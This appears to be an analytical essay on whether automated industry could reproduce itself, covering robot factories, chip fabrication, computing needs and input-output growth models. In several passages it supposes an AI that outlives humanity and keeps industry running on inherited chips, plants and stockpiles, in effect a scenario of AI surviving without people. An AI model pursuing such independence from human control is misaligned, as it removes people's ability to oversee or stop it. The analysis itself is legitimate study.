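The Japanese industrial robot manufacturer FANUC has for decades used its own robots to make more robots at its complex near Mount Fuji. In 2003 the company's American branch claimed that the factory made about 50 robots a day and could run for up to 30 days without supervision. Engineers call such a plant a "lights-out" factory because it can run in the dark, with nobody on the production floor.

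FANUC uses robots to help build other robots, but it buys metal, chips and precision gear reducers from outside suppliers. The gear reducers, which come from companies such as Nabtesco, convert a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement at a robot's joint. FANUC also employs thousands of people, including those who design, sell and service the robots. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, state that factories where robots construct other robots have never existed outside fiction. This is correct only if the robots have to do everything needed to build the next ones.

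The claimed 30 unsupervised days would also fall well short of full independence. If a plant has 50 machines and needs a person once every 30 days, each machine needs attention on average only once in 1,500 days, or about every four years, which is excellent reliability. But a supply chain of 1,000 such plants would need someone to step in about 33 times a day. If nobody came, the first plants to stop would soon deprive others of materials.

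Lights-out production is easiest where a factory makes large numbers of nearly identical products. Xiaomi says that its automated factory in Beijing, which opened in 2024, can make ten million smartphones a year with few people on the production lines. The factory does not make its own assembly machines, and the components that are hardest to make, such as processors, memory and camera sensors, arrive finished.

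Makers of humanoid robots have announced plans that sound closer to self-replication:

| Company and date | What the company claimed or planned | Work left to people or suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Agility Robotics, 2023 | A factory in Oregon able to make up to 10,000 robots a year, with some of its robots moving containers there | More than 500 planned jobs |
| Apptronik and its manufacturing partner Jabil, 2025 | Trials in which robots would sort, inspect and deliver parts and do some assembly, and might eventually help build more robots | Most assembly during the trials, and the making of components such as chips |
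| Figure, 2025 | A production line able to make up to 12,000 robots a year, with robots helping to assemble others and carry materials | The making of chips and raw materials |

These are companies' own figures, and production capacity is not the same as actual output. An industry could automate useful jobs such as moving containers and delivering parts without coming any closer to making a motor. *More Recent Developments* recounts that Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a self-reproducing system needs from outside, including materials, energy, information, finished parts and tools. For a humanoid robot factory, the frame includes chip plants, magnet makers, mines and the power grid. Zuse began building an automatic assembly machine but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

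Replacing the last worker on the assembly line would improve information closure for one step of production, but the factory would still have to buy the same parts. For example, many robot motors contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China produces most of the world's supply. In April 2025, after China restricted exports of these magnets, Elon Musk said that the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

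## Computer chips, the hardest parts to make on a small scale

A bare Nvidia H100 AI chip weighs about 1.5 grams. The machine that prints its finest patterns weighs 180 tons, more than the entire seed factory NASA described in 1980, and a chip factory contains hundreds of other machines. This is why chips come first on most lists of vitamin parts, the parts brought in from outside, but an industry without people would eventually have to make them.

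### What a chip plant contains

A chip factory, or fab, starts with wafers, thin disks of silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a circuit pattern onto it, etch away the areas the film no longer covers, and add thin layers of metal or insulation. Then they clean the wafer and begin the next layer. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an article by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, describes a leading fab as hundreds or thousands of specialized machines that carry out thousands of steps. Such a fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Each cubic foot of air inside may contain at most 10 or 100 particles half a micron across or larger.

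The electronics plant in NASA's lunar factory was to be far smaller, with a mass that the team put at 3 tons in one estimate and 7 tons in another. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives the higher estimate and a power draw of perhaps 20 kilowatts, citing a personal communication for both figures. A large modern fab draws something like 100 megawatts, or 5,000 times as much. A single extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine of the type that prints the finest patterns weighs 180 tons, about 26 times as much as the 7-ton plant, and draws roughly a megawatt.

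The comparison is a little unfair, since the chips of 1980 had features more than a hundred times as wide as today's finest and were much easier to make. But storing the factory's 272-billion-bit description of itself would have taken about 4 million 64-kilobit chips, the most advanced memory chips then on the market. At one chip a minute, the factory would have needed nearly eight years to make them, but it was supposed to copy itself in one year. Tape or disks could have held most of the data, but the factory would then have had to make those.

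Fabs also need unusual materials. A Deloitte forecast of trade restrictions on chipmaking lists gases such as silane; the metals gallium, germanium and antimony; and precision lenses, mirrors and photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern). NASA's list of 18 elements leaves out copper, which now forms most of the wiring in advanced chips, and tin, which EUV machines vaporize with a laser to produce their light. Older chips had aluminum wiring, so they would fit the list better.

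The machines have long supply chains of their own. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Each has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and a laser from Trumpf. Few companies can use such equipment well. According to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could then make logic chips below 10 nanometers on a commercial scale, though China's SMIC has since produced 7-nanometer chips. Two other large chipmakers, UMC and GlobalFoundries, had chosen not to compete at that level because of the cost of keeping up with rivals, which an AI with no rivals could ignore.

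Designers of lunar industry usually postpone the problem. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* reports on a proposal by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, to narrow what they call the "Silicon Gap" during the early stages of lunar industry. The term refers to the dependence on imported electronics. Metzger and colleagues want to close the gap completely, by putting the lithography machines in one laboratory that would supply every other site. An industry with a hundred factories would then need only one chip plant, which would save a lot of equipment. Although no robot has yet built a lithography machine anywhere, they expected that after another couple of decades of progress, robots would build them on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

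### The weight of the equipment

Freitas and Merkle divided several tons of chipmaking equipment by several ounces of its chips to get a weight ratio of about 35,000. That is the number of ounces in a metric ton, so the ratio illustrates Friedman's argument for importing chips but does not describe any actual fab.

They also calculate that a machine finishing one chip a minute would need 24 days to make its own weight in chips. This is correct only if each chip weighs one ounce per ton of the machine's weight. If each chip weighs 1.5 grams, a one-ton machine would take more than 15 months.

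But no machine has to make its own weight in chips. A copy of the machine in this example contains only a few ounces of them, which the original could make in an hour or two. The ratio matters mainly for launch costs. If an industry used 100 kilograms of chips a year, imported chips would take 70 years to outweigh a 7-ton chip plant. An AI with no suppliers cannot import chips, so it needs a complete production line.

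A fab can shrink to some extent because it contains many copies of the same machine. If its 1,000 machines were of 200 types, a plant with a much lower output could manage with one of each, though it would stop whenever a machine broke down unless it kept spares. Shrinking it further would require changing the machines or the process. Research centers such as imec in Belgium already process advanced wafers in small numbers, but they have large staffs and buy their machines from the same suppliers as everyone else.

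### How many chips the industry would use

The number of chips needed depends on how much computing a robot needs, which nobody knows. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 1 PFLOP/s, would probably be enough to do what a human brain does. His plausible range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Suppose that an industry has a million robots, each using 1 PFLOP/s continuously. A server with eight H100 chips has a peak speed of about 30 PFLOP/s, so the robots need about 33,000 servers. If a server lasts five years, the industry must replace about 6,700 a year, which takes about 53,000 AI chips. Roughly 60 chips of this size fit on a standard wafer, and if 70% of them work, the plant needs about 1,300 wafers a year. With cooling, each server draws about 12 kilowatts. The table repeats the calculation across Carlsmith's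 range:

| Compute per robot | Servers in use | Replacement servers a year | Power for the servers | Wafers a year for replacement AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 330 | 67 | 4 megawatts | 13 |
| 0.1 PFLOP/s | 3,300 | 670 | 40 megawatts | 130 |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 33,000 | 6,700 | 400 megawatts | 1,300 |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 330,000 | 67,000 | 4 gigawatts | 13,000 |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 3.3 million | 670,000 | 40 gigawatts | 130,000 |

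These calculations are only illustrative, and several of the assumptions make the results too low. The peak speed applies to low-precision arithmetic in which half of the numbers are zeros, and real programs usually run much slower. The wafer count leaves out memory chips, which need their own production lines, and the many small chips that control a robot's motors. The table also leaves out computing for the AI that plans and manages the industry.

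Even so, a fab that processed 1,000 wafers a day could make a year's supply of AI chips in a little over a day at the central estimate, or in about four months at the top of the range. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures and one EUV machine made 150 an hour, that machine could expose a year's wafers at the central estimate in about a week.

One advanced fab would be far larger than the industry needed, unless the robots needed a great deal of computing. The fab's equipment suppliers would be even more oversized. If an EUV machine lasted 20 years, the industry would have to build only one every 20 years, but it would still have to keep the means to polish the mirrors and make the laser. General-purpose workshops might do some of this work between other jobs. For the most specialized steps, it might be easier to make several machines at once and store the spares.

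### Living off stored chips

An AI that outlived humanity would inherit a large stock of chips. Nvidia has sold millions of chips at least as powerful as the H100. If the AI inherited five million and used 53,000 a year, as in the central estimate, they would last more than 90 years. At 100 PFLOP/s per robot, all five million could control only about 190,000 robots.

The five-year life assumed in these sums is closer to an accounting convention than a physical limit, because companies often retire working servers when newer ones become cheaper to run. In 2024 Meta reported that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s about 200 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 8% of the chips would have failed per year, which implies an average life of around 12 years. Some of the faulty chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, but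 chips might fail faster as they age, and 54 days is too short to tell.

Chips can last much longer. The computers on the two Voyager spacecraft have run since 1977, with some failures. Their circuits are far coarser than an H100's and carry much less current in each wire, so they are weak evidence about how long modern chips last.

Chips wear out partly because the current gradually moves metal atoms in the wiring until a wire breaks. By the standard formula for this kind of wear, cooling a chip from 80 to 60 degrees Celsius typically makes the wiring last about five times as long. An AI could therefore make its chips last longer by running them more slowly and keeping them cooler, but it would then need more of them at once or have to think more slowly. Solder joints, fans and power supplies would still fail, but they are much easier to replace than chips.

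A stockpile of chips would give the AI decades to build a chip plant, so it wouldn't have to finish one before its other machines wore out. Like any stock of vitamin parts, the stockpile would help much less with growth.

### Making older chips

The AI could also use less advanced chips. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, is made with a 7-nanometer process that does not need EUV machines. It uses about 1.8 times as much electricity as an H100 for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic. The V100, introduced in 2017 and made with a 12-nanometer process, uses about 3.4 times as much as an H100. At the central estimate, a million robots would need roughly 700 megawatts with A100s or 1.4 gigawatts with V100s, instead of 400 megawatts with H100s. Part of the difference comes from improvements in chip design, so new chips made with the old processes might be more efficient than the A100 and V100.

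Giving up EUV would therefore eliminate the need for the 180-ton machine and its suppliers, though the chips would use modestly more power. But the other lithography machines are also very complicated, and a 12-nanometer plant still needs pure silicon, special gases and hundreds of machines.

Much older processes are simpler, but the chips they produce would need too much power. In the late 1990s, ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, became the first to sustain a trillion operations a second. It had thousands of Pentium Pro processors and drew about 850 kilowatts. A robot that needed 1 PFLOP/s would require a thousand such computers and 850 megawatts. An AI could use less power because it would not need ASCI Red's high-precision arithmetic, but even if special-purpose chips made with the same process were a hundred times as efficient, each robot would need 8.5 megawatts.

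The smallest working chip plants make even cruder chips. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, a student in New Jersey, used secondhand equipment in a garage to make chips with about 100 transistors each. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has developed a line called Minimal Fab, in which machines about 30 centimeters wide process half-inch wafers. Each machine keeps the wafer sealed inside, so the line does not need a clean room. This is good evidence that simple chips do not require a giant factory, but it does not show closure, because the machines contain lasers, sensors and chips made elsewhere.

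Chips of this kind might be good enough to control motors, pumps and furnaces. An industry could make them itself and save its stockpile of advanced chips for the AI. Ellery's printed electronics, which *Are self replicating machines feasible* also covers, might be enough for the simplest controls. None of these methods comes close to making a chip that could run a large AI.

### Needing less computation

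More efficient AI would make both of the other approaches easier. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while the computing speed per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year for five years, a task that now takes 1 PFLOP/s would take about 0.03 PFLOP/s. The million robots would then need about 40 wafers a year and about 12 megawatts for their servers. A stock of five million chips would be enough for much longer than most of the chips would keep working.

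But the plant would be no simpler, because making 40 wafers takes every type of machine that making 1,300 does. Efficiency makes the plant smaller only by allowing the AI to use an older process. A thirtyfold saving would more than offset the extra electricity used by chips like the V100, but going back to the processes of the 1990s would take much larger gains.

The trend might also not continue. Researchers achieved these gains by running experiments that took large amounts of computing power, which a small industry might not have. A smaller model might also do worse work. The Samsung engineer describes a vision system that confuses two very similar seals and puts the wrong one into a machine, which could cause a fab enormous losses. An AI that used a smaller model to save chips might make more of these mistakes and lose its chip plant as a result.

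### The dispute over growth

An industry that only needs to replace its existing chips can make new ones slowly. Writers disagree about whether chip production would limit an industry that was trying to grow quickly.

The Samsung engineer thinks they would. In the article's scenario, AI can do all digital office work at ten times human speed and has capable humanoid robots. Over the next two to three years, this would raise the annual growth of leading-edge chip capacity from 14% to only 16.8–18.2%. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of five.

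In this view, robots would add little because fabs already process wafers automatically and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. Most of the delays have other causes. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. A wafer can spend months in the fab. Companies usually need one or two years of trial production before a new process yields enough working chips, since a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. AI could analyze the results faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers.

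The engineer has direct experience of these delays but calls the growth figures a guess. The article also gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others; the yearly figure is much closer to the truth.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) is much more optimistic. Its author, who writes as djbinder and works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, models an American economy in which robots and AI have replaced all workers. In this model, energy expands more slowly than chipmaking or any other important sector, taking roughly four years to double. Machinery output doubles within months. If factories run around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

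One argument for this view is that chips account for a small share of the equipment that a growing economy needs, so the economy could afford to start many fabs early to make up for the long wait. But the model divides the economy into only 71 sectors, so it treats a lithography machine much like other machinery of the same price. It also assumes that new production comes from American factories, although the only company that makes EUV machines is Dutch. A shortage of one kind of machine could therefore delay growth without appearing in the model.

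The two forecasts also cover different periods. Fabs might grow slowly for three years, as the engineer expects, and then much faster once new equipment factories are running.

After that, the importance of chips would depend largely on how much computing each robot needs. At 1 PFLOP/s each, 300 million robots would use 80 million AI chips. Five fabs, each processing 1,000 wafers a day, could make that many in about a year, though the memory chips would require more fabs. At 100 PFLOP/s each, the same robots would need the output of 500 such fabs. Their servers would also use more than three times as much electricity as the world now generates, so power might run short before chips did.

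## Estimates from national production statistics

The faster of the two chip forecasts comes from a calculation about the whole economy. Its author, Damon Binder (djbinder), a physicist by training, asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and reinvested everything they made. He starts from official records of what American industries bought and owned in 2017 rather than from a factory design. *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that such an economy could double in about a year with no new technology except the AI and robots that replace the workers. The calculation also lists the industries a self-reproducing economy needs, but it doesn't give a minimum size.

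### From purchases to a growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) traces the method to the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output tables in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The tables work well for such predictions because the materials needed to make a car or a bridge change little from year to year.

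The 2017 American table covers 398 sectors that each have a row, for what they sell, and a column, for what they buy. The calculation needs three matrices, all measured per dollar of yearly output:

- *A* contains the materials and services that each sector uses up, such as the electricity that goes into aluminum.
- *B* contains the equipment and buildings that each sector must own.
- *D* contains the equipment and buildings that wear out each year.

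If *x* is the output of every sector and the economy reinvests whatever is left after replacing its losses, the fastest steady growth rate *g* satisfies

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The left side is the surplus, and the right side is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. This is the viability condition from the theory of closure with durable equipment added. A positive *g* means that the economy can more than replace itself.

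Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 45 cents of materials and requires 60 cents' worth of equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. After 45 cents for materials and 6 cents to replace worn equipment, 49 cents is left for new equipment. Each additional dollar of yearly output requires 60 cents of equipment, so the economy can grow by 49/60, or about 0.82 a year.

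The real table combines data of different quality. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles it, reports equipment for only about 70 groups of industries, so every sector in a group gets the same ratio of capital to output. Binder also adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry depends on, raising total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance, and they are less polished than the main text.

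The growth rate also depends on how many hours the machines run. Most of Binder's results assume what the Census Bureau calls emergency utilization, in which factories run around the clock, as they might in a war, but still stop for maintenance. A robot economy could plausibly run this way, since robots do not need rest.

### Replacing the workers

To remove human labor, the model adds two sectors, one that makes robot bodies and one that sells computing. Each industry then buys robots and computing in proportion to what it used to spend on wages. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it works day and night. An eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, and replaces the thinking of about 130 workers if Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

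The model treats the robot sector as a blend of existing industries. The sector's purchases are a weighted average of the purchases of machinery makers (40%), electronics makers (30%), carmakers (20%) and electrical equipment makers (10%). The model can therefore show what it would cost to produce robots of this type in large numbers, but it does not establish that anyone could build one able to do the work.

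With these additions the economy grows by 0.788 a year. These are continuous rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate, or 0.693/0.788 = 0.88 years. The main results are:

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, central costs, current working hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Part 1, central costs, emergency utilization | 0.788 | 10.6 months |
| The same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | 0.46 | 18 months |
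| The same as the second row, with costlier mining and energy and with construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Emergency utilization, without the capital that serves human workers | 1.15 | 7.2 months |
| The same as the fifth row, but with electrified industry and solar power | 0.48 | 17 months |

The rate of 1.15 comes from changes that Binder made in the third part of the series. He considers the safest change to be removing offices, parking lots, driver's cabs and payroll services, which an economy without workers does not need. Others are more speculative, such as building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, which makes sense when newer machines will soon outnumber the old ones.

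Part 3 also repeats the calculation with older American tables and finds that the possible growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Factories saved labor by installing more machinery, so each dollar of output now needs more capital. If robots made labor cheap again, some of the old methods would be economical again. In the most favorable version, an economy that mixes methods from five different years could grow at a continuous rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year, doubling in under five months. But the old tables contain no robots or chips, so the model assumes these are made with 2017 methods. Older methods might simplify a steelworks, but the industry would still have to produce modern chips.

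### Why a six-week payback does not double the economy

A robot that replaces labor costing $30 an hour and works all 8,760 hours of the year does about $260,000 worth of work. If it costs $30,000, it pays for itself in about six weeks. The robot's work is worth that much because the economy already has the lathes, furnaces and power lines it works with, so the payback time for one robot does not imply that the number of robots could double every six weeks. If robots became abundant and the other machines did not, an extra robot would soon have little to do.

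In Binder's model, robots account for 1.4% of the growing economy's output and data centers for 0.5%. Construction accounts for 19.5% and machinery for 17.1%, followed by metals, vehicles and electronics. Making labor free would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85, so even a robot that recovered its cost almost immediately would add little to growth.

*The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, explains why the price of a robot is misleading. The price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over many years. To double the number of robots quickly, the owner must pay for a second factory within the doubling time, so the charge rises by the ratio of those years to the doubling time.

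Suppose $3,000 of the $30,000 pays for factory equipment whose cost is spread over ten years. To double in six weeks, the robots would have to pay for that equipment about 87 times as fast. The equipment charge would rise to roughly $260,000 per robot, so each robot would cost nearly $290,000 and take more than a year to repay that cost. The repayment time and the doubling time match at a little under five months. Even that is too short, because most of the other $27,000 pays for parts and materials from suppliers that also have to build new plants.

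### Forethought's estimate of robot growth

Forethought estimates how quickly robots might double in number with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. One method compares the value that American manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its equipment. In 2022 these were $2.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion, so manufacturing would take about two years to add as much value as its equipment is worth. (The note gives the manufacturing figure in billions, but only trillions make sense.) Forethought expects the gains from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots, and superhuman management to shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. Its final estimate of the doubling time is roughly one year or less.

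The other method starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories, and of building them quickly, lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Excluding the wages of the engineers and managers who now help make robots might shorten it to about a year. Forethought is less confident in this method.

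These results agree well with Binder's, but they are not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the manufacturing comparison, and Binder's series grew partly out of Arnscheidt's earlier work. Binder's calculation is more complete because it includes the mines, power stations and building firms that a comparison limited to manufacturing leaves out. Forethought also expects the growth rate to double with experience, after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

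Both estimates describe what production could achieve if the machines existed and someone used them this way. Vasco Grilo thinks Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Grilo wrote this when introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder that Moorhouse published in 2026.

### What slows growth, and what would slow survival

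Some limits on growth, such as construction delays, would hardly affect an industry of constant size. If a factory takes time τ to start working in an economy that grows at rate *g*, each dollar of its cost is effectively e^(*g*τ) dollars, because the money could have been growing elsewhere. At a growth rate of 0.79, a six-month wait makes the factory about 48% more expensive. Waits of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66. If structures took two years and equipment six months, it would fall to 0.46.

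In practice, the average wait is about half the construction time, because builders do not need all the materials on the first day. Binder thinks robot crews could finish most structures in three to six months. He cites Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build, though most factories take one to two years.

The penalty disappears for an industry with no growth, since e⁰ is 1. Such an industry only has to order replacements early enough. The four years it takes to build a chip plant are a serious obstacle to doubling every year, but an AI that expects its present plant to last twenty years can start building the next one in year fifteen.

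As the economy grows, miners have to use poorer ore, and halving the amount of copper in the ore doubles the rock they must dig and crush for each ton of metal. Binder estimates that in an economy five times the present size, copper mines would need twice as much equipment per ton of metal, while iron mines would need only 20% more. Poorer ore would therefore slow growth very little. Oil is a harder limit. By the article's estimate, it would run short somewhere between a doubling and a quadrupling of the economy, after which industry would have to run mainly on other energy.

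A small industry would not come close to these limits. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. At a thousandth of today's consumption of 100 million barrels a day, they would last about 41,000 years. People have mined about 800 million tons of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings and equipment. An industry without people could recycle this copper for a very long time.

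The present economy would also need time to change its composition, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at the maximum rate. In Part 2, Binder uses the 71-sector model behind his chip forecast to find the fastest route to the composition that allows maximum growth. The first doubling of electricity output takes about four years, but he expects the second to take only another two. Demolishing unneeded buildings and reusing their components would save at most a few months, partly because most equipment is already being used to make things that people need, and partly because a house contains little that is useful in a steelworks.

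Only the first of these reasons would disappear with the people. An AI that survived them could use their trucks, power stations and machine shops immediately, but their houses would be of little use except as scrap. However, the model assumes that the economy keeps working throughout the change. If most plants stopped on the first day, the AI would have to restart them before it could rebalance the economy.

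### How soon an energy system repays itself

Solar power cuts the fastest growth rate by more than half because panels and their supporting equipment take a lot of energy to make. If an energy system needs time *T* to deliver as much energy as went into building it, no economy that depends on it can grow faster than 1/*T*. For solar power in an electrified economy, *T* is about 1.6 years with today's methods, counting everything that suppliers use. This limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the equipment in other sectors lowers the limit to 0.48.

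In the fourth part of the series, Binder estimates how far better engineering could reduce this. His solar panel is a plastic film with two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter and is unrolled across the ground and held down with steel staples. Every component needs to last only a year. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After including the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in building them, Binder finds that doubling would take 16 days if energy were the only limit.

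This limit comes from one sector, and the economy as a whole might grow far more slowly. Binder suspects that vehicles, robots and chips would be harder to speed up, because they have long supply chains and their production time can't be calculated from a simple physical formula. The film has also been designed but not built, and one catalyst in its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

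For an industry that only has to survive, durable panels do almost as well as the film system. If a conventional panel takes one year to generate the energy needed to make it and lasts 25 years, replacing it takes 4% of its output. The film system would need about 3%, but a factory would have to remake the entire solar field every year. If that factory stopped for a year, the industry would lose its power. Conventional panels would give the robots much longer to repair the factory.

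### Why the equations have no smallest solution

Like von Neumann's original model, Binder's assumes that production works equally well at any scale. If a list of outputs *x* satisfies the growth equation, so does *x* divided by a thousand, with the same *g*.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* claims that its growth rate also applies to an economy "built from scratch". This is true only once the new economy is large enough to have at least one working plant of every necessary kind. Binder acknowledges that fixed recipes ignore the efficiencies of producing at greater volume, and he counts this as a reason to expect faster growth. But an economy much smaller than the present one would lack some of the efficiencies we have now, which is a reason to expect it to grow more slowly or not at all.

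As with EUV machines, the model treats imported goods as if local factories could produce them. The international comparison in Part 1, which repeats the calculation with free labor for 18 countries, provides an unintended example of this. New Zealand, which has about five million people, comes out at 0.64 a year, ahead of the United States at 0.54 on the same 45-sector table. A rate of 0.64 implies that New Zealand's industry could double itself in 13 months without any trade, even though the country has no plant that makes advanced chips and buys most of its industrial machinery abroad.

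The list of sectors is still useful because it shows that machinery, construction, metals, electricity and electronics are necessary, while most of the service economy is not. But each sector is broad because, as Binder notes, tracking the millions of products made each year would be unrealistic. All ball and roller bearings, for example, are in one sector. An economy could therefore have some output in every sector and still be unable to make something it needs.

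The industry has a minimum size because it needs some equipment however little it produces. A plant that makes a tenth as much acid still needs a reactor, a pump, and a person or machine to monitor them.

### How small plants have been

Economists call the smallest output at which a plant has nearly its lowest unit cost the *minimum efficient scale*. It depends on prices and competitors, and an owner who falls below it may go bankrupt with machinery that works perfectly well. The technical minimum is the smallest plant that works at all, and it is often far smaller:

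| Product | Typical large plant | Smaller operations | What makes further shrinking difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Several million tons a year | A mill in Mesa, Arizona, that turns scrap into about 280,000 tons of bar a year; foundry furnaces that melt less than a ton at a time | Small furnaces lose heat faster, and scrap mills need scrap |
| Aluminum | 300,000 to more than a million tons a year | The smelter at Lochaber in Scotland, with just under 50,000 tons a year; the first plant in Pittsburgh, which made about 50 pounds a day in 1888 | The electric current must keep the bath molten |
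| Flat glass | About 200,000 tons a year from one float line | Studio furnaces that hold around 100 kilograms, for glass shaped by hand | Very flat sheets need a long line that runs continuously |
| Polysilicon, the pure silicon used in chips and solar cells | 100,000 tons a year or more | Plants of a few thousand tons a year | The plant has to purify and recycle corrosive gases |
| Ball bearings | Millions of bearings a year | Workshops that make single bearings to order, usually with bought-in balls | Precise grinding machines and very clean steel |
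| Ammonia | 1,000 to 3,000 tons a day | A wind-powered pilot plant in Morris, Minnesota, that makes about 25 tons a year | Small compressors waste energy |

The ammonia plant in Minnesota is about 40,000 times smaller than the largest conventional ones, but it uses the same chemical reaction and makes usable fertilizer, at a higher cost. In polysilicon production, an economic minimum can look like a technical one. In 2010 China required new solar-grade plants to make at least 3,000 tons a year, because small ones used too much energy and some dumped their waste. China would not have needed this rule if smaller plants were technically impossible.

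Some plants are also easier to scale down than others. An aluminum smelter is a long row of nearly identical pots, each of which makes roughly 800 tons a year, so a small industry could use only a few of them. Smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours per ton, so one pot needs about 1.4 megawatts around the clock. A float glass line cannot be divided this way because a single ribbon of glass passes through every stage. To make much less glass, the industry would have to return to an older method and accept sheets that are less flat.

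None of the small operations in the table has closure. The Arizona mill bought its furnace and rollers from a specialist manufacturer, and the workshop that makes one bearing at a time relies on steel from a large mill. The table shows that individual steps can be done on a small scale, but not that a complete set of small plants could build one another.

### The cost of smallness

An AI without competitors could accept very high unit costs, as long as its machines could still replace themselves. Binder's growth rate gives a rough idea of how inefficient they could be. If about 10% of the equipment wears out each year and the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year, the equipment must make about 0.89 of its own value each year. An industry of constant size has to make only 0.10. The AI's industry could therefore need nearly nine times as much equipment for the same output before it began to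 shrink.

As an engineering rule of thumb, the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power 0.6. A plant with a thousandth of the capacity then costs about a sixty-third as much, or 16 times as much per ton of output. A ninefold increase in equipment per ton therefore corresponds to plants about 240 times smaller than today's. If the equipment lasted twice as long, so that only 5% wore out each year, the industry could maintain nearly 18 times as much equipment per ton, and its plants could be about 1,300 times smaller. Slower wear is plausible because official depreciation rates also count machines that owners scrap when better ones appear.

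This calculation stretches the engineers' rule far beyond its usual use, which is comparing plants that differ in size by a factor of ten or so. It also ignores the extra energy and materials that small plants waste. Even so, it suggests that bulk industries could shrink by a factor of hundreds before high costs alone made survival impossible. Binder's own tests of higher costs are consistent with this. His economy still grows by 0.166 a year when every kind of mining needs 20 times as much capital.

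Alternatively, the AI could keep plants at their present size and run them part-time. On the same assumptions, a constant-size industry would need to run its plants only about a ninth of the time. If it needed 10,000 tons of steel a year, the Arizona mill could make that in about two weeks. Idle machinery would still rust, but bearings, rollers and cutting tools wear mainly when in use. The AI could not save this wear if it built small plants that needed nine times as much equipment per ton, because it would have to run them nearly all the time.

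Some processes are also hard to interrupt. If an aluminum pot loses power for more than a few hours, the metal and salts inside it freeze, and restarting it is slow and expensive. A float glass line normally runs continuously for ten years or more, and cooling its furnace can ruin the lining. The AI might run such a line once, store several decades' worth of glass, and rebuild the furnace when the stock ran low. Stockpiling works for glass, which keeps indefinitely, but not for rubber seals or some chipmaking chemicals.

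### One plant for every product

Product variety is harder to deal with than low volume. Suppose an industry needs 2,000 different products, and the smallest plant for each weighs 500 tons on average. The plants would weigh a million tons in total, however little of each product the industry uses. If they last 20 years, the industry must replace 50,000 tons of equipment a year. Each plant would then need to produce an average of 25 tons a year, and many would finish that work within days.

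If each plant could make ten of the products, the total would fall to 100,000 tons. Machine shops, foundries and some chemical plants can switch products by changing a program, a mold or the contents of a tank, and rolling mills can switch shapes by changing the rollers. Products can't share equipment if a trace of one would spoil the next. For example, a reactor that has held an ordinary industrial chemical may never again be clean enough for the acids used on silicon wafers.

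The figures in this example are invented, and no one has counted the products that a minimal industry would need. The input-output table has only 398 rows, far too few to list them separately. The customs classification that most countries use has more than 5,000 categories of goods, but even one category, "ball bearings", covers thousands of sizes sold by a single large manufacturer. Many of the categories are food, clothing or furniture, which machines can do without. Others, such as the solvents and polishing powders used to make chips, may be essential even if the industry uses only a few kilograms a year.

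Redesigning the products is therefore likely to save more than shrinking the plants. An industry that used three sizes of bearing and five kinds of steel would need fewer tools, molds and production lines than one that kept every current design. Each simplification makes some machine heavier or less efficient, but the surplus in Binder's calculation suggests that the industry could tolerate many such changes.

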